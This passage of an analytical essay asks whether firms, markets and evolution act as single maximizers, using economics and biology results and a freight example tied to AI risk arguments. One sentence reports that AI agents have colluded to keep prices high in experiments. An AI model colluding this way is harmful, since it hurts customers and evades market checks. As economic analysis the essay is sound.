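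These theorems concern what groups could do, but real groups may be more orderly. Chiappori and Ekeland report that British and French data on family spending support a tendency for purchases to fall when prices rise. The cheesemaker and the brewer violate this tendency. It makes demand more predictable, but it is a weaker property than having one objective.

### Adding up utilities

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, reached a result that seems to contradict Arrow's. Suppose that every member of a group meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Mongin (1994) gives the conclusion as a formula. The group's utility must be

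*U* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*,

where each *u* is a member's utility, each *a* is the weight that member gets, and *b* is a constant.

This would settle the argument about the depot. Suppose the port, motorway and station are worth 10, 9 and 0 to Ash, 0, 10 and 5 to Birch, and 2, 0 and 10 to Cedar. These numbers fit the rankings that formed a cycle, but with equal weights the totals are 12, 19 and 15, so the motorway wins. If Cedar's weight is doubled, the totals are 14, 19 and 25, and the station wins. Harsanyi avoids Arrow's result by using the strength of preferences as well as their order. But he assumes that the group is consistent and works out what form its objective must take. He doesn't show that a group of companies will be consistent, or what the weights should be.

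In *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, Negishi (1960) proved that a market in competitive equilibrium, where supply matches demand and no single buyer or seller can influence prices, maximizes a weighted sum of consumers' utilities. Each consumer's weight is inversely proportional to how much utility they would get from a little more income. If utility is the logarithm of income, for example, someone with 90,000 gets nine times the weight of someone with 10,000. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* describes this as "one dollar one vote".

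So a competitive market does maximize something, but what it maximizes depends on who owns what. If the cheesemaker inherits a fortune, the new equilibrium maximizes a different sum. Negishi's model leaves out much of what makes competition worrying. His consumers care only about their own consumption, so the model has nothing like the fish farms' pollution. He assumes that companies don't become more efficient as they grow, whereas Dai expects AGI to make large companies much more efficient. He also assumes that each company treats the market price as fixed, which is unrealistic when there are only three freight companies.

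### The market for peppers and mushrooms

The AI researcher John Wentworth wanted to know the utility function of the world's financial markets, and he argued that they don't have one. He held this view although it is very hard to take money from markets reliably, and people often assume that a system nobody can exploit must be maximizing something. Soares later wrote up his debate with Wentworth as a dialogue.

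In the dialogue, Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms. Both have logarithmic utility, but Alice cares twice as much about a given percentage change in her peppers as in her mushrooms, and Bob is the reverse. If *p* is the number of peppers and *m* the number of mushrooms, we can write Alice's utility as 2 ln *p* + ln *m* and Bob's as ln *p* + 2 ln *m*. Alice values one more mushroom at *p*/2*m* peppers, and Bob values it at 2*p*/*m*. When the price is 3 peppers per mushroom, they stop trading once Alice has 6 peppers for every mushroom and Bob has 1.5. (The dialogue swaps these two ratios, so its figures need correcting.)

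An outsider then offers 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms, all or nothing. Suppose Alice owns almost everything in the market, with 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms. The deal would increase her peppers by half and halve her mushrooms, changing her utility by 2 ln 1.5 − ln 2, or about +0.12, so she accepts. In another market Bob owns almost everything, with 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms. The deal would triple his peppers and halve his mushrooms, changing his utility by ln 3 − 2 ln 2, or about −0.29, so he refuses. The price was 3 in both markets, so the outsider couldn't have predicted the answer from the price.

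A single person's choices can also depend on how much they already have, and the second market has fewer peppers. But Bob would refuse even if he owned exactly what Alice owned in the first market. The same offer for the same goods would then get a different answer because the owner was different, so no ranking of the market's total peppers and mushrooms can fit both choices. In Negishi's terms, the weight has moved from Alice to Bob.

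Soares replied that totals are the wrong thing to rank, because a gain for Alice is a different outcome from a gain for Bob. The market might have consistent preferences about who gets what.

In Wentworth's second example, a market made up of Alice and Bob can accept two trades. In the first, Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first trade and Bob vetoes the second, although accepting both would have left Alice with 2 more peppers and Bob with as many mushrooms as before. Nobody can trick this market into giving its goods away, but it passes up a sure gain, which a single maximizing agent wouldn't do.

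### Side deals

Soares answered that capable traders would accept both trades, and that Alice would then give Bob a pepper. Each would be one pepper better off. Wentworth pointed out that this requires a private deal outside the market's normal prices. Soares agreed, but expected people who want resources to fight for the chance to make such deals.

Sometimes the agents would only need to agree in advance. Suppose the market is about to receive one of two offers, with equal probability. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, and in the other their positions are reversed. If each can veto any offer that would lose them money, neither gains anything. If they agree to accept whichever offer comes, each gains $499,999.50 on average, even if they can't pay each other afterwards.

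This persuaded Wentworth, who set out a version of the argument with a co-author in *Why Not Subagents?*. In their example, the two of them, John and David, share a pizza and swap it for another only if both agree. Mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy are worth 2, 3 and 1 to John, and 1, 2 and 3 to David. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but if they can only get there by way of anchovy, John would refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy and David would refuse to swap anchovy for pepperoni.

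John and David could each give up one veto under a contract. Suppose this changes the topping from mushroom to anchovy on one evening in ten, and from anchovy to pepperoni on another. John loses 1 on the first evening and gains 2 on the second, while David gains 2 and loses 1, so over ten evenings each is 1 better off. If the second change happened on three evenings in ten, David would gain 2 but lose 3. They could fix this by drawing lots so that David's concession applied only a third of the time.

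*Why Not Subagents?* concludes that maximizers have a reason to keep making such contracts until the group acts as a single maximizer. Wentworth and his co-author present this as an intuitive argument that still needs a rigorous proof. They also admit that the members might fail to agree on how to share the gains. For example, Alice and Bob have 2 extra peppers to divide, and their utility functions don't determine that each should get one. Soares thought they would need a shared idea of fairness.

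The argument also may not show that avoiding waste requires a complete ranking. If John and David knew that an offer of anchovy would be followed by one of pepperoni, they could avoid waste by agreeing to accept both, without deciding whether anchovy is better than mushroom.

Wentworth also defended the narrower point that the human pancreas and thalamus both use the body's energy but won't start trading it with each other. Soares accepted that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding being exploited. The remaining prediction is about groups of agents clever enough to notice the gains, and AI agents working for companies might well be that clever.

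### Efficient groups with changing weights

A group needn't have a single objective even if its decisions are always efficient, meaning that no alternative would make one member better off without making another worse off. Chiappori and Ekeland consider such groups, which under standard assumptions maximize a weighted sum of their members' utilities. The group has a single objective only if the weights stay the same, but they can change with prices and income, because these affect the members' power.

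Families are a useful test because their members know one another well and bargain every day. Chiappori and Ekeland report that studies of household spending strongly reject the idea that families with several adults choose like one person, but don't reject it for people living alone. Couples' spending fits the model of an efficient group in which the weights on each partner's preferences change. Their spending also depends on which partner receives a benefit, which wouldn't happen if the couple had one fixed objective. So people can bargain quite well and still not form a single maximizer.

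In principle, a contract could fix the weights in advance, but disagreements about the future make this difficult. Suppose Ash puts the chance that fuel prices will rise at 80 per cent, and Birch puts it at 20 per cent. They instruct a shared AI agent to start with equal weights. According to *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), efficient instructions would shift weight towards whichever company predicted events better. If fuel prices rise, the agent should give Ash four times as much weight as Birch. Both companies can agree to this beforehand because each expects to be right. If Ash did equally well on ten separate predictions like this, it would have more than a million times Birch's weight, and the agent would in effect be working for Ash.

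A group may also agree on something for contradictory reasons. Ash and Birch could each pay a bookmaker 1 to arrange a bet of 10 between them on fuel prices. Each expects to win 6, so each is glad to pay, but together they are certain to lose 2. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that such agreements make it very hard to respect everyone's preferences at once. Under the paper's two conditions for following unanimous preferences, a group can respect everyone's preferences only if all its members assign the same probabilities to events. The three freight companies might come close to sharing probabilities if they all rented their forecasting agents from the same supplier.

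A group may also abandon its own plans if its members discount the future at different rates. Suppose one of two equal partners values a benefit next year at 90 per cent of the same benefit now, and the other at 50 per cent. Their company can pay each of them 100 in five years or 130 in six. If both partners count equally, the combined value today is about 62 for the first option and 71 for the second, so they plan to wait. But when the fifth year arrives, taking the money is worth 200 and waiting is worth 182, so they take it. To keep to the plan, they would have to remember their original weights and give the patient partner more weight each year. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) argues that a consistent objective for such a group has to depend on its history in this way.

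### AI agents that bargain well

AI agents could help companies find and keep such agreements by comparing thousands of possible contracts, specifying what happens if fuel prices rise, and checking that everyone follows the terms. For instance, Ash and the region's only port could gain as much from a contract as from merging. If the port supplied Ash at cost in return for a fixed fee of 1,000 a day, each would make 200 a day more than when they set prices separately, and customers would pay the same lower price as after a merger.

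That contract also benefits the customers, but a contract only has to benefit the companies that sign it. If Ash, Birch and Cedar agreed to keep their prices high, as AI agents have done in some experiments, the cheesemaker could no longer play one against another. The group would then lack one of the features that Drexler thought made many agents safer than one.

Bargaining can also restrain competition. In Alexander's fish farm example, a binding contract would have kept the filters on. So the same bargaining skill that could stop companies from sacrificing everything to competition could also make them act more like one agent.

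That agent's objective would depend on who took part in the bargaining. It might include Ash's wish to keep its drivers and Cedar's wish for a steady dividend, with more weight given to the owners in the stronger bargaining position. The drivers and customers would count only as far as the owners cared about them or the companies still needed them.

Giving each AI agent a bounded task wouldn't prevent this. An agent can negotiate a contract and then stop, but the contract can bind the companies for ten years. *Why Not Subagents?* points out that an outsider could charge for arranging deals that a market has missed. An AI broker could sell this as a bounded service, one deal at a time. After enough of these deals, the companies might choose much as a single maximizer would, even though every agent that negotiated for them had finished its task.

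## Whether competition between firms selects for maximizers

Even companies that never make such deals could each come to resemble a maximizer. If wasteful companies close and efficient ones expand, the survivors might eventually behave as if they were maximizing profit, whatever their owners or AI agents intended. Hendrycks's argument about selfish AI agents depends on markets selecting in roughly this way. Economists have studied the idea since 1950 and found many cases in which the survivors are not the maximizers.

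### Good enough to survive

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that a company needs positive profits to survive, which is a much weaker requirement than maximum profits. It only has to do better than its actual rivals. Alchian wrote that "even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits." If Ash, Birch and Cedar all planned their routes badly, the company with the least bad routes would prosper.

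A firm can survive competition without knowing why. Alchian imagines thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving, even though the drivers chose it by chance. If the gas stations move to another road, the pattern of travel will change without any driver changing course.

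The same could happen in freight. Suppose the price of fuel doubles and none of the three companies reacts. Ash's lorries happen to use the least fuel, so Ash makes more money than the others and buys more of the same lorries. After a few years the region's average lorry uses less fuel, as if the companies had responded to the price. In Alchian's own example, every employer could truthfully say that wages never affect how many people they hire, and higher wages would still favor the companies that happened to employ fewer people per machine.

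Long survival is also weak evidence of skill, since a haulier that has been in business for a century may just have been lucky. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would remain after a thousand years.

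Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in 1953. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) recounts his view that natural selection among businesses helped to justify treating them as profit maximizers. He argued that a business that happens to act like a well-informed maximizer will gain the resources to expand, and one that doesn't will tend to lose them. Owners may rely only on habit or hunches, but the surviving businesses will behave *as if* their owners had calculated everything. The economist Stephen Enke argued that intense competition would bring Alchian's view and Friedman's together, because the most successful firm under such competition is probably doing about as well as any firm could.

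Alchian was more cautious, because competition can only select among practices that companies try. If nobody has thought of the most profitable way to run a freight company, competition can't select it.

### A ceiling on selection

A simple model makes this limit precise. If a company has a share *s* of the market and grows at a rate *g*, its share changes at the rate

d*s*/d*t* = *s*(*g* − *ḡ*),

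where *ḡ* is the average growth rate of all the companies, weighted by their shares. A company gains share if it grows faster than the average and loses share if it grows more slowly. Suppose Cedar, Birch and Ash start with a third of the market each and grow continuously at 2, 4 and 6 per cent a year.

| Year | Cedar's share | Birch's share | Ash's share | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 4.0% |
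| 50 | 9% | 24% | 67% | 5.2% |
| 100 | 2% | 12% | 87% | 5.7% |

No company in this market has become better at carrying freight. The average has risen only because Ash now carries a larger share of the freight, and it will keep approaching 6 per cent without passing it. In this model, the average rises at a rate equal to the variance of the companies' growth rates, again weighted by their shares. Selection therefore eventually removes the differences it depends on. Once Ash has nearly the whole market, little variance remains and the average almost stops rising.

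Cedar is 2.7 times its original size after 50 years. A company can lose market share without closing, and a family that wants a steady dividend might not mind. Cedar is in danger only if the market grows too slowly for all three companies to expand, or if a small company can't match the prices of a large one.

Selection alone therefore pushes steadily in one direction and then stops. It goes further only if something new appears, such as a company that can grow at 8 per cent. Even then, a newcomer that started at a hundredth of Ash's size would take about 230 years to catch up.

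Alchian thought new ways of doing business come from deliberate innovation, trial and error, and imitation that goes wrong. A company that copies a successful rival badly may do something better by accident, and others will then copy the mistake. He doubted that trial and error would lead to the best method, comparing it to a nearsighted grasshopper on a heap of rocks. The grasshopper can reach the top of one rock by always moving upward, but it might have to climb down first to reach the top of the heap.

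AI could make it far cheaper to invent and test new methods. How much this would improve the best method available depends on where each attempt starts. Suppose all attempts start from the same point and the quality of the resulting routing methods is normally distributed. On average, the best of ten attempts will be 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, the best of a thousand 3.2, and the best of a million 4.9. Going from a thousand attempts to a million therefore increases the gain by only about half. If each year's attempts instead start from the previous year's best method, gains can accumulate up to the limit of what is physically possible.

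This research could consist entirely of bounded tasks, with each agent spending a week on a routing method and the next starting from its result. Selection between companies would then continually have new methods to act on.

Easy copying could instead weaken selection. If all three companies rent agents from the same supplier and adopt every improvement overnight, they will grow at similar rates, and selection will have little difference to act on. Their methods might still improve quickly through imitation, without any company taking customers from another. The important competition would then be between the suppliers of the agents.

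### Order without maximizers

The economist Gary Becker showed in 1962 that a market can be orderly even if its members aren't maximizing anything, though people often take order as evidence that they are. *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer* (Peck, 2006) describes his example of a consumer who chooses at random from everything they can afford, with every affordable combination equally likely. On average, such consumers still buy less of something when its price rises.

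Suppose each shipper has 60 to spend on road and rail loads and chooses in this way. When a road load costs 2, a shipper can buy at most 30, and the average purchase is a third of that, or 10. If the price rises to 3, the maximum falls to 20 and the average to about 6.7. The average falls because the higher price removes some of the options, even though no shipper has decided to economize.

With two goods, the average choice of a crowd choosing at random even passes the consistency test that the cheesemaker and the brewer failed as a pair, although each of them was consistent individually. So testing a group's choices for consistency is not a reliable way to tell whether its members are rational.

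Becker concluded that the main evidence for treating households as if they were rational equally supports treating them as if they were irrational (quoted in Fresh Economic Thinking). This is a problem for Friedman, because we can't tell from a successful prediction about demand which description is right. But Becker didn't remove rationality completely. In *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, Langlois (2009) recalls the economist Israel Kirzner's reply that Becker's consumers take prices as given. Somebody has to set those prices, and Becker's argument doesn't explain how they do it.

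Thirty years later, Gode and Sunder (1993) tested a market in which random traders also set the prices. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, they replaced people with programs that named prices at random. As Ladley (2012) describes in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, each market had 12 traders, divided into buyers and sellers. Each buyer knew privately what a unit was worth to them, and each seller knew what it cost them to supply one. Buyers called out bids and sellers called out offers, and whenever a bid met an offer, the two traded.

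In some markets the traders were graduate business students. In others they were programs that picked whole numbers between 1 and 200 without learning or looking at the market. The two types of program differed only in whether they could trade at a loss.

Gode and Sunder ran the experiment with five different patterns of supply and demand, and measured efficiency as the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieved. The students and the random programs that couldn't trade at a loss both achieved close to 99 per cent, and their prices settled near the level economic theory predicts. Programs without that rule achieved no more than about 90 per cent, and their prices never settled.

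A small example in Tubaro (2009), *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, helps explain why this works. Suppose customers have five loads, worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 to them, and hauliers have five lorries that can each carry one load, at costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The total gain is largest, at 24 − 9 = 15, when the three cheapest lorries carry the three most valuable loads. If instead the load worth 10 goes on the lorry that costs 9, the load worth 8 on the one that costs 7, and so on, nobody makes a loss, but the total gain is only 5.

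Avoiding losses is therefore not enough, and the rules of the auction account for the rest. Only the highest bid and the lowest offer count at any moment. A customer with a valuable load can bid high, and a haulier with a cheap lorry can offer a low price, so these two tend to trade first. As they leave the market, the range of prices at which anyone can still trade narrows towards the theoretical range, here between 5 and 6.

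Tubaro disputes the name "zero intelligence" because a real trader needs some understanding to recognize a bad deal and refuse it, whereas Gode and Sunder treated the rule against losses as something the market imposes. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* repeated the experiment and found that the results depend heavily on a previously unnoticed detail of the auction rules. Ladley also reports that efficiency falls when traders trade in several linked markets, which is common in freight, where a shipper may need a lorry, a crane and a place on a ship. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, accepts that trader intelligence affects some market outcomes and not others.

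Smarter traders don't always make a market more efficient, either. In the simulated auctions of *Trading Restrictions, Price Dynamics and Allocative Efficiency*, smart traders made the market less efficient unless the rules restricted what they could do. So companies that replace simple pricing programs with very capable agents can't assume that the market will work better.

A market of this sort is a bounded optimizing process with no maximizer in it. Trade stops once the three loads are on the three lorries, because there is nothing left to gain. It would start again if someone found a cheaper way to run a lorry, so here too the process can continue without end only if people keep finding new methods.

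### When the best method keeps changing

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter studied companies that satisfice, meaning that they search only until they find an option that is good enough. These companies follow rules of thumb because working out the most profitable action takes a lot of skill and computation. Blume and Easley explain that selection can still produce the result Friedman expected. If prices stay fixed and every company has access to the same technology, the companies whose rules happen to earn the most will reinvest the most and eventually dominate. The industry will then look as if it consists of maximizers, even though none of its companies worked out the most profitable action.

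Prices usually change as some companies grow and others shrink. Suppose Ash waits until its lorries are full, and Birch always leaves on time. If nearly every haulier waits, customers in a hurry will pay a lot extra for punctuality, and Birch will do best. As punctual companies grow, they compete for those customers, the extra payment shrinks, and waiting becomes the better rule. Which rule does better depends on how many companies already follow it, so selection doesn't consistently favor either one.

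In an earlier paper, *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley found that if such a market settles down, only profit maximizers remain. But it might not settle down, because each company's profitability depends on how much capital all the others have. Inefficient companies can even drive out efficient ones. This weakens the case that competition has a steady direction. Freight might become cheaper for decades while the kind of company that competition favors keeps changing.

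### Profit maximizers that fail

Even with a fixed technology, maximizing profit can be a bad way to survive. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, define profit as a company's expected total payout to its owners, with later payments counting for less. In their model, earnings vary randomly, and a company fails when its capital runs out.

Keeping more money in the company protects it against a run of losses, but the owners have to wait for that money, and each extra dollar adds less protection than the last. A profit maximizer therefore keeps capital only up to a certain level and pays out everything above it. Because the company's reserves never exceed that level, a run of losses long enough to exhaust them is certain to come eventually.

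Suppose that Birch gains 1 million in six years out of ten and loses 1 million in the other four, at random. Its owners make the most money by keeping up to 3 million in the company and taking the rest. If Birch starts with 3 million and they do this, it will last about 21 years on average, and it is sure to fail eventually. If it kept all its gains instead, it would have a 70 per cent chance of never failing, because its reserves would tend to grow faster than losses could use them up.

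A company can pay a steady dividend and still have this chance, as long as the dividend is smaller than its average earnings. Cedar's family, who want such a dividend, may have chosen a better policy for survival than owners who want as much profit as possible.

Dutta and Radner argue that companies like Cedar can still raise money, because investors only require the return they could get elsewhere. If that is 8 per cent and a company could earn them 12, its founder can offer 8 and use the difference to build up reserves. When new companies start every year, some of those that don't maximize will last forever, so their number grows, while the maximizers keep failing. After a very long time, almost none of the surviving companies will be maximizers.

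Companies that last forever can take a very long time to match the maximizers in number. If ten maximizers like Birch start each year and last about 21 years each, there will be roughly 200 of them at any moment. If one company that lasts forever also starts each year, the lasting companies will need about 200 years to catch up. The number of companies may also be the wrong measure. Dutta and Radner mention a related model in which companies that aim to survive become the great majority, but the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth.

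This result only partly eases the worry about an unbounded optimizer. Many of the survivors build up resources without a fixed limit, as Bostrom expected of an agent with an open-ended goal, even though they don't maximize their owners' profit. Critch's concern about entities that only want to acquire more fits this model better than a concern about companies devoted to their shareholders.

### Beating rivals

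A company can also survive by hurting itself, provided it hurts its rivals more. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, calls this behavior spiteful and shows that it can work when companies are large enough to affect the market.

Suppose only Ash and Birch serve a region. The price of a load is 100 minus the total number of loads they carry each day, and each load costs them 10. If each company maximizes its profit given what the other does, both carry 30 loads, the price is 40, and each earns 900. Now Ash increases its loads to 45. The price falls to 25, so Ash earns 675, a quarter less than before, and Birch earns 450, half what it did before. If investors abandon whichever company earns less, Ash will survive.

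Birch can protect itself by also carrying 45 loads, but the price then falls to 10 and neither company earns anything. Sloth and Whitta-Jacobsen (2006), in *Economic Darwinism*, report that selection leads to this outcome in Schaffer's model of two companies. The same thing would happen if both companies treated the price as beyond their control. Fernando Vega-Redondo found that a larger group of companies also reaches this outcome if they copy whichever rival did best and occasionally experiment.

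Customers gain from this because they get more freight at a lower price. But Sloth and Whitta-Jacobsen find that the same pressure makes things worse when one company's activity does real damage to the others. Suppose the two companies fish a lake instead, and each boat's daily catch sells for 100 minus the total number of boats, because the boats deplete the fish. Each boat again costs 10 to run. Two ordinary profit maximizers would send out 30 boats each and catch fish worth 2,400 a day between them. Selection would push them to 45 boats each, and their combined catch would be worth only 900 a day. Neither company would make a profit, and their customers would get much less fish.

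Alexander's fish farmers ruined the lake because each wanted more money. These companies overfish more than they would if each simply wanted more money, because selection favors the company that earns more than its rival.

Sloth and Whitta-Jacobsen assume that a company that does badly replaces its manager with someone who has fresh ideas, since it can't hire a clone of its successful rival's manager. A company with AI managers could run a copy of its rival's. Vega-Redondo's result suggests that this might change little in the freight example, because copying the winner leads to the same price.

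### Investors who get it right

If competition between firms doesn't reliably select for maximizers, their investors might. Investors who misjudge firms should lose money to those who judge them accurately, so the accurate ones should eventually control most of the capital.

Investors who maximize their expected wealth don't necessarily win this contest. Suppose a trader can repeatedly make a bet that has a 60 per cent chance of doubling their stake and otherwise loses it. A trader who wants the highest expected wealth will stake everything every time, because each bet multiplies expected wealth by 1.2. After ten bets, their expected wealth is more than six times their starting wealth, but there is a 99.4 per cent chance that they have nothing. If a trader instead stakes a fifth of their wealth each time, it grows by only about 2 per cent per bet in the long run, but they never go bankrupt.

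This policy is known as the Kelly rule. Blume and Easley explain that when investors follow fixed rules, the market favors those whose share of total wealth has the highest expected growth rate. Rational investors with other goals can lose to investors whose rules are not a sensible way to pursue any goal. So selection can favor a kind of maximizer here, but one that maximizes the growth of its share of wealth.

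Investors with correct beliefs do end up with the wealth if all investors are equally patient and can bet on every possible event. An investor who is sure that fuel prices won't rise will sell whatever they would own if prices did rise, since they think that's impossible, and will have nothing if it happens.

When investors can't bet on everything, the mistaken ones may win. Blume and Easley give the example of optimists who overvalue an asset and push up its price. Sensible investors see that it is a poor buy, so they save less and spend more now. This is the right decision for them, but the optimists keep saving and in time own nearly everything, much as owners who saved overtook owners who spent.

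### How thorough selection is

Selection in real industries appears far from complete. The economist Chad Syverson and others have found that even within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, some factories produce much more than others from the same labor, equipment and materials, and that these gaps tend to last. If competition quickly removed every producer less productive than the best, there would be few such gaps.

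Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson also separated how efficiently factories produce from how much customers will pay for their products. They found that survival depended on profitability, which depended heavily on demand. A haulier with old lorries and loyal customers may outlast a more efficient one that nobody has heard of. Competition then favors whatever makes people choose a company, which might be good service, a familiar name or skillful manipulation.

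These gaps exist in an economy where good methods spread slowly, and AI may make them spread faster. Dutta and Radner found one exception to their result. If anyone can copy the most productive company instantly and without limit, and investors can't recover some of the cost of starting a company, they will finance only profit maximizers. Any delay in copying, however short, leaves some room for companies that don't maximize profit.

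Takeovers could add to the pressure. A company that hoards money is a tempting target, but Dutta and Radner note that a buyer risks losing the knowledge of the managers it replaces. If that knowledge is in software that comes with the company, a takeover is less risky, which makes it harder for Cedar's family to keep large reserves.

For a freight company, copying will probably stay slow. A rival could install Ash's agents in an afternoon, but it would still need lorries, depots and customers who trust it. A company made almost entirely of software would come much closer to the exception. Among such companies, Friedman might be right about which ones get financed. Each maximizer would still pay out its reserves and eventually fail, but investors would replace it with another.

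## What evolution and bureaucracies maximize

Friedman appealed to natural selection to justify treating companies as profit maximizers, but biologists disagree about whether natural selection maximizes anything. Bureaucracies are the other common example of something that grows without anyone planning it, but the best-known theory of bureaucracy assumes that each official tries to maximize their budget.

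### Fisher's theorem and the Price equation

In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which states that a population's fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness. An organism's fitness is roughly the number of offspring it leaves, and the variance measures how much this number differs between organisms for genetic reasons. A variance is never negative, so the theorem seems to imply that natural selection never makes a population less fit. Fisher compared the theorem to the second law of thermodynamics.

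An equation that George Price published in 1970 makes the theorem easier to follow. It splits the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next into two parts:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

Here *z* is a parent's value for the trait, such as its height, *w* is its number of offspring, and Δ*z* is the difference between its offspring's height and its own. A bar marks an average. The first part, selection, is positive if taller parents tend to have more offspring. The second part, transmission, is the average difference between offspring and parents, with each parent weighted by its number of offspring.

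Suppose half the plants in a field are 10 centimeters tall and leave one offspring each, while the other half are 20 centimeters tall and leave three. After a dry summer, all the offspring are 1 centimeter shorter than their parents. Selection adds 2.5 centimeters to the average height and transmission takes off 1, so the average rises from 15 to 16.5. The Price equation splits the change in an average into these two parts, and it works equally well for companies. It doesn't explain why tall plants leave more offspring or predict whether they will next year.

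Fisher's theorem comes from using fitness as the trait. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so selection adds the variance divided by the average. In the field, the average number of offspring is 2 and the variance is 1, so selection adds 0.5. If the new plants leave as many offspring as their parents did, the average rises to 2.5. The average growth rate of the freight companies rose for the same reason.

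Sexual reproduction complicates this, because a parent passes on some of its genes and not its whole combination. In the version for separate generations that Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, explains, the increase is

*S* = *V*/*w̄*,

where *V* is the additive genetic variance, the part that comes from adding up the average effect of each gene.

*S* is only part of the change in fitness. Most biologists missed this for decades, until Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, worked out what Fisher had meant. Fisher treated everything else that affects fitness, including the weather, crowding and even changes in the mix of genes, as a change in the environment. If tall plants shade their neighbors, every plant may leave fewer offspring as tall ones spread, although the tall ones still leave the most. Selection therefore improves a population's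 fitness for the conditions of a moment ago. Price concluded that average fitness is about as likely to fall under natural selection as to rise.

This didn't trouble Fisher, who expected a species' average growth rate to stay close to zero however long selection continued. A species whose rate stayed well above zero would eventually overwhelm the earth, and one whose rate stayed well below zero would die out.

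### From an average of three to an average of one

Selection alone can reduce a population's average fitness by two thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose animals meet in random pairs, reproduce at rates equal to these payoffs, and have young that behave as they do. Defectors then always reproduce faster than cooperators, so a few defectors in a population of cooperators will take over, and average fitness will fall from about 3 to 1.

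If a share *x* of the animals cooperate, a cooperator gets 3*x* on average and a defector gets 5*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + 4*x*. Defectors are always ahead, by 1 + *x*. *An optimal strategy to solve the Prisoner's Dilemma* analyzes the game with the replicator equation, which has the same form as the equation for the companies' market shares. With these payoffs it becomes

d*x*/d*t* = −*x*(1 − *x*)(1 + *x*),

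so the cooperators' share falls whenever there are animals of both kinds. The average payoff is 1 + 3*x* − *x*², which falls with it. In the table, the first and last rows include what a lone newcomer of the other kind would get.

| Cooperators' share | A cooperator gets | A defector gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| 75% | 2.25 | 4.00 | 2.69 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
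| 25% | 0.75 | 2.00 | 1.69 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Fisher's theorem holds even while the average payoff falls. When half the animals cooperate, cooperators get 1.5 and defectors get 3, so the variance in payoffs is about 0.56. If those payoffs stayed fixed, the spread of defectors would raise the average at that rate. But as defectors spread, every animal also meets fewer cooperators, which lowers the average at a rate of about 1.31. The average therefore falls at a rate of 0.75.

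Biologists have seen this happen in φ6, a virus that infects bacteria. *The impact of random frequency-dependent mutations on the average population fitness* describes an experiment in which two strains competed inside the same host cells. The invading strain did better than the resident strain while it was rare, but the population's average fitness was lower after the invader took over than before.

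Gardner (2017) argues in *The purpose of adaptation* that we should look at individual fitness rather than the average. Selection favors whatever increases an individual's own fitness, so asking what benefits each animal correctly predicts that defection spreads. The falling average refutes only the older idea that organisms adapt for the good of their species.

The population moves steadily toward defection, and would return to it if someone replaced half the defectors with cooperators. But it doesn't maximize how well its members do. Saying that it maximizes the share of defectors only restates that direction, and some other games have no such direction. If three types beat one another in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors, each can spread and decline in turn forever. In the prisoner's dilemma, change also stops once the last cooperator dies, until a new kind of behavior appears.

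### Grafen's defense of maximization

Individual organisms might maximize something even if the population they belong to does not. Biologists who study behavior routinely treat animals as if they were trying to maximize their fitness, and this often leads to good predictions. The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to justify the practice mathematically by connecting the Price equation with the methods economists use to model rational choice.

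As Birch explains, Grafen proved that if every organism has the best available traits, selection has no differences to act on, and no available alternative would spread if it appeared. Conversely, if both of those conditions hold, every organism has the best available traits. Grafen also proved that if all the organisms fall equally short of the best, selection again has no differences to act on, but a better trait would spread. If some organisms do better than others, genes associated with doing better become more common.

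The proofs assume that there is no mutation and that all organisms face the same conditions. Grafen later extended them to social behavior, but not to cases like the prisoner's dilemma, where the payoff from a behavior depends on how common it is.

Birch objects that a population may not stay at its best even if it gets there. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects a person against malaria, but two copies cause severe anemia. If everyone had one copy, everyone would have the best available trait, but on average a quarter of their children would have no copy and a quarter would have two. Real populations settle at a mixture in which some people lack protection and others have severe anemia. A new mutation might one day give protection without the anemia, but only if malaria remains a threat for long enough. Grafen had already drawn attention to such cases. Birch suggests that biologists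 should look for the particular conditions under which organisms maximize fitness, since theory alone may never show that they do so in general.

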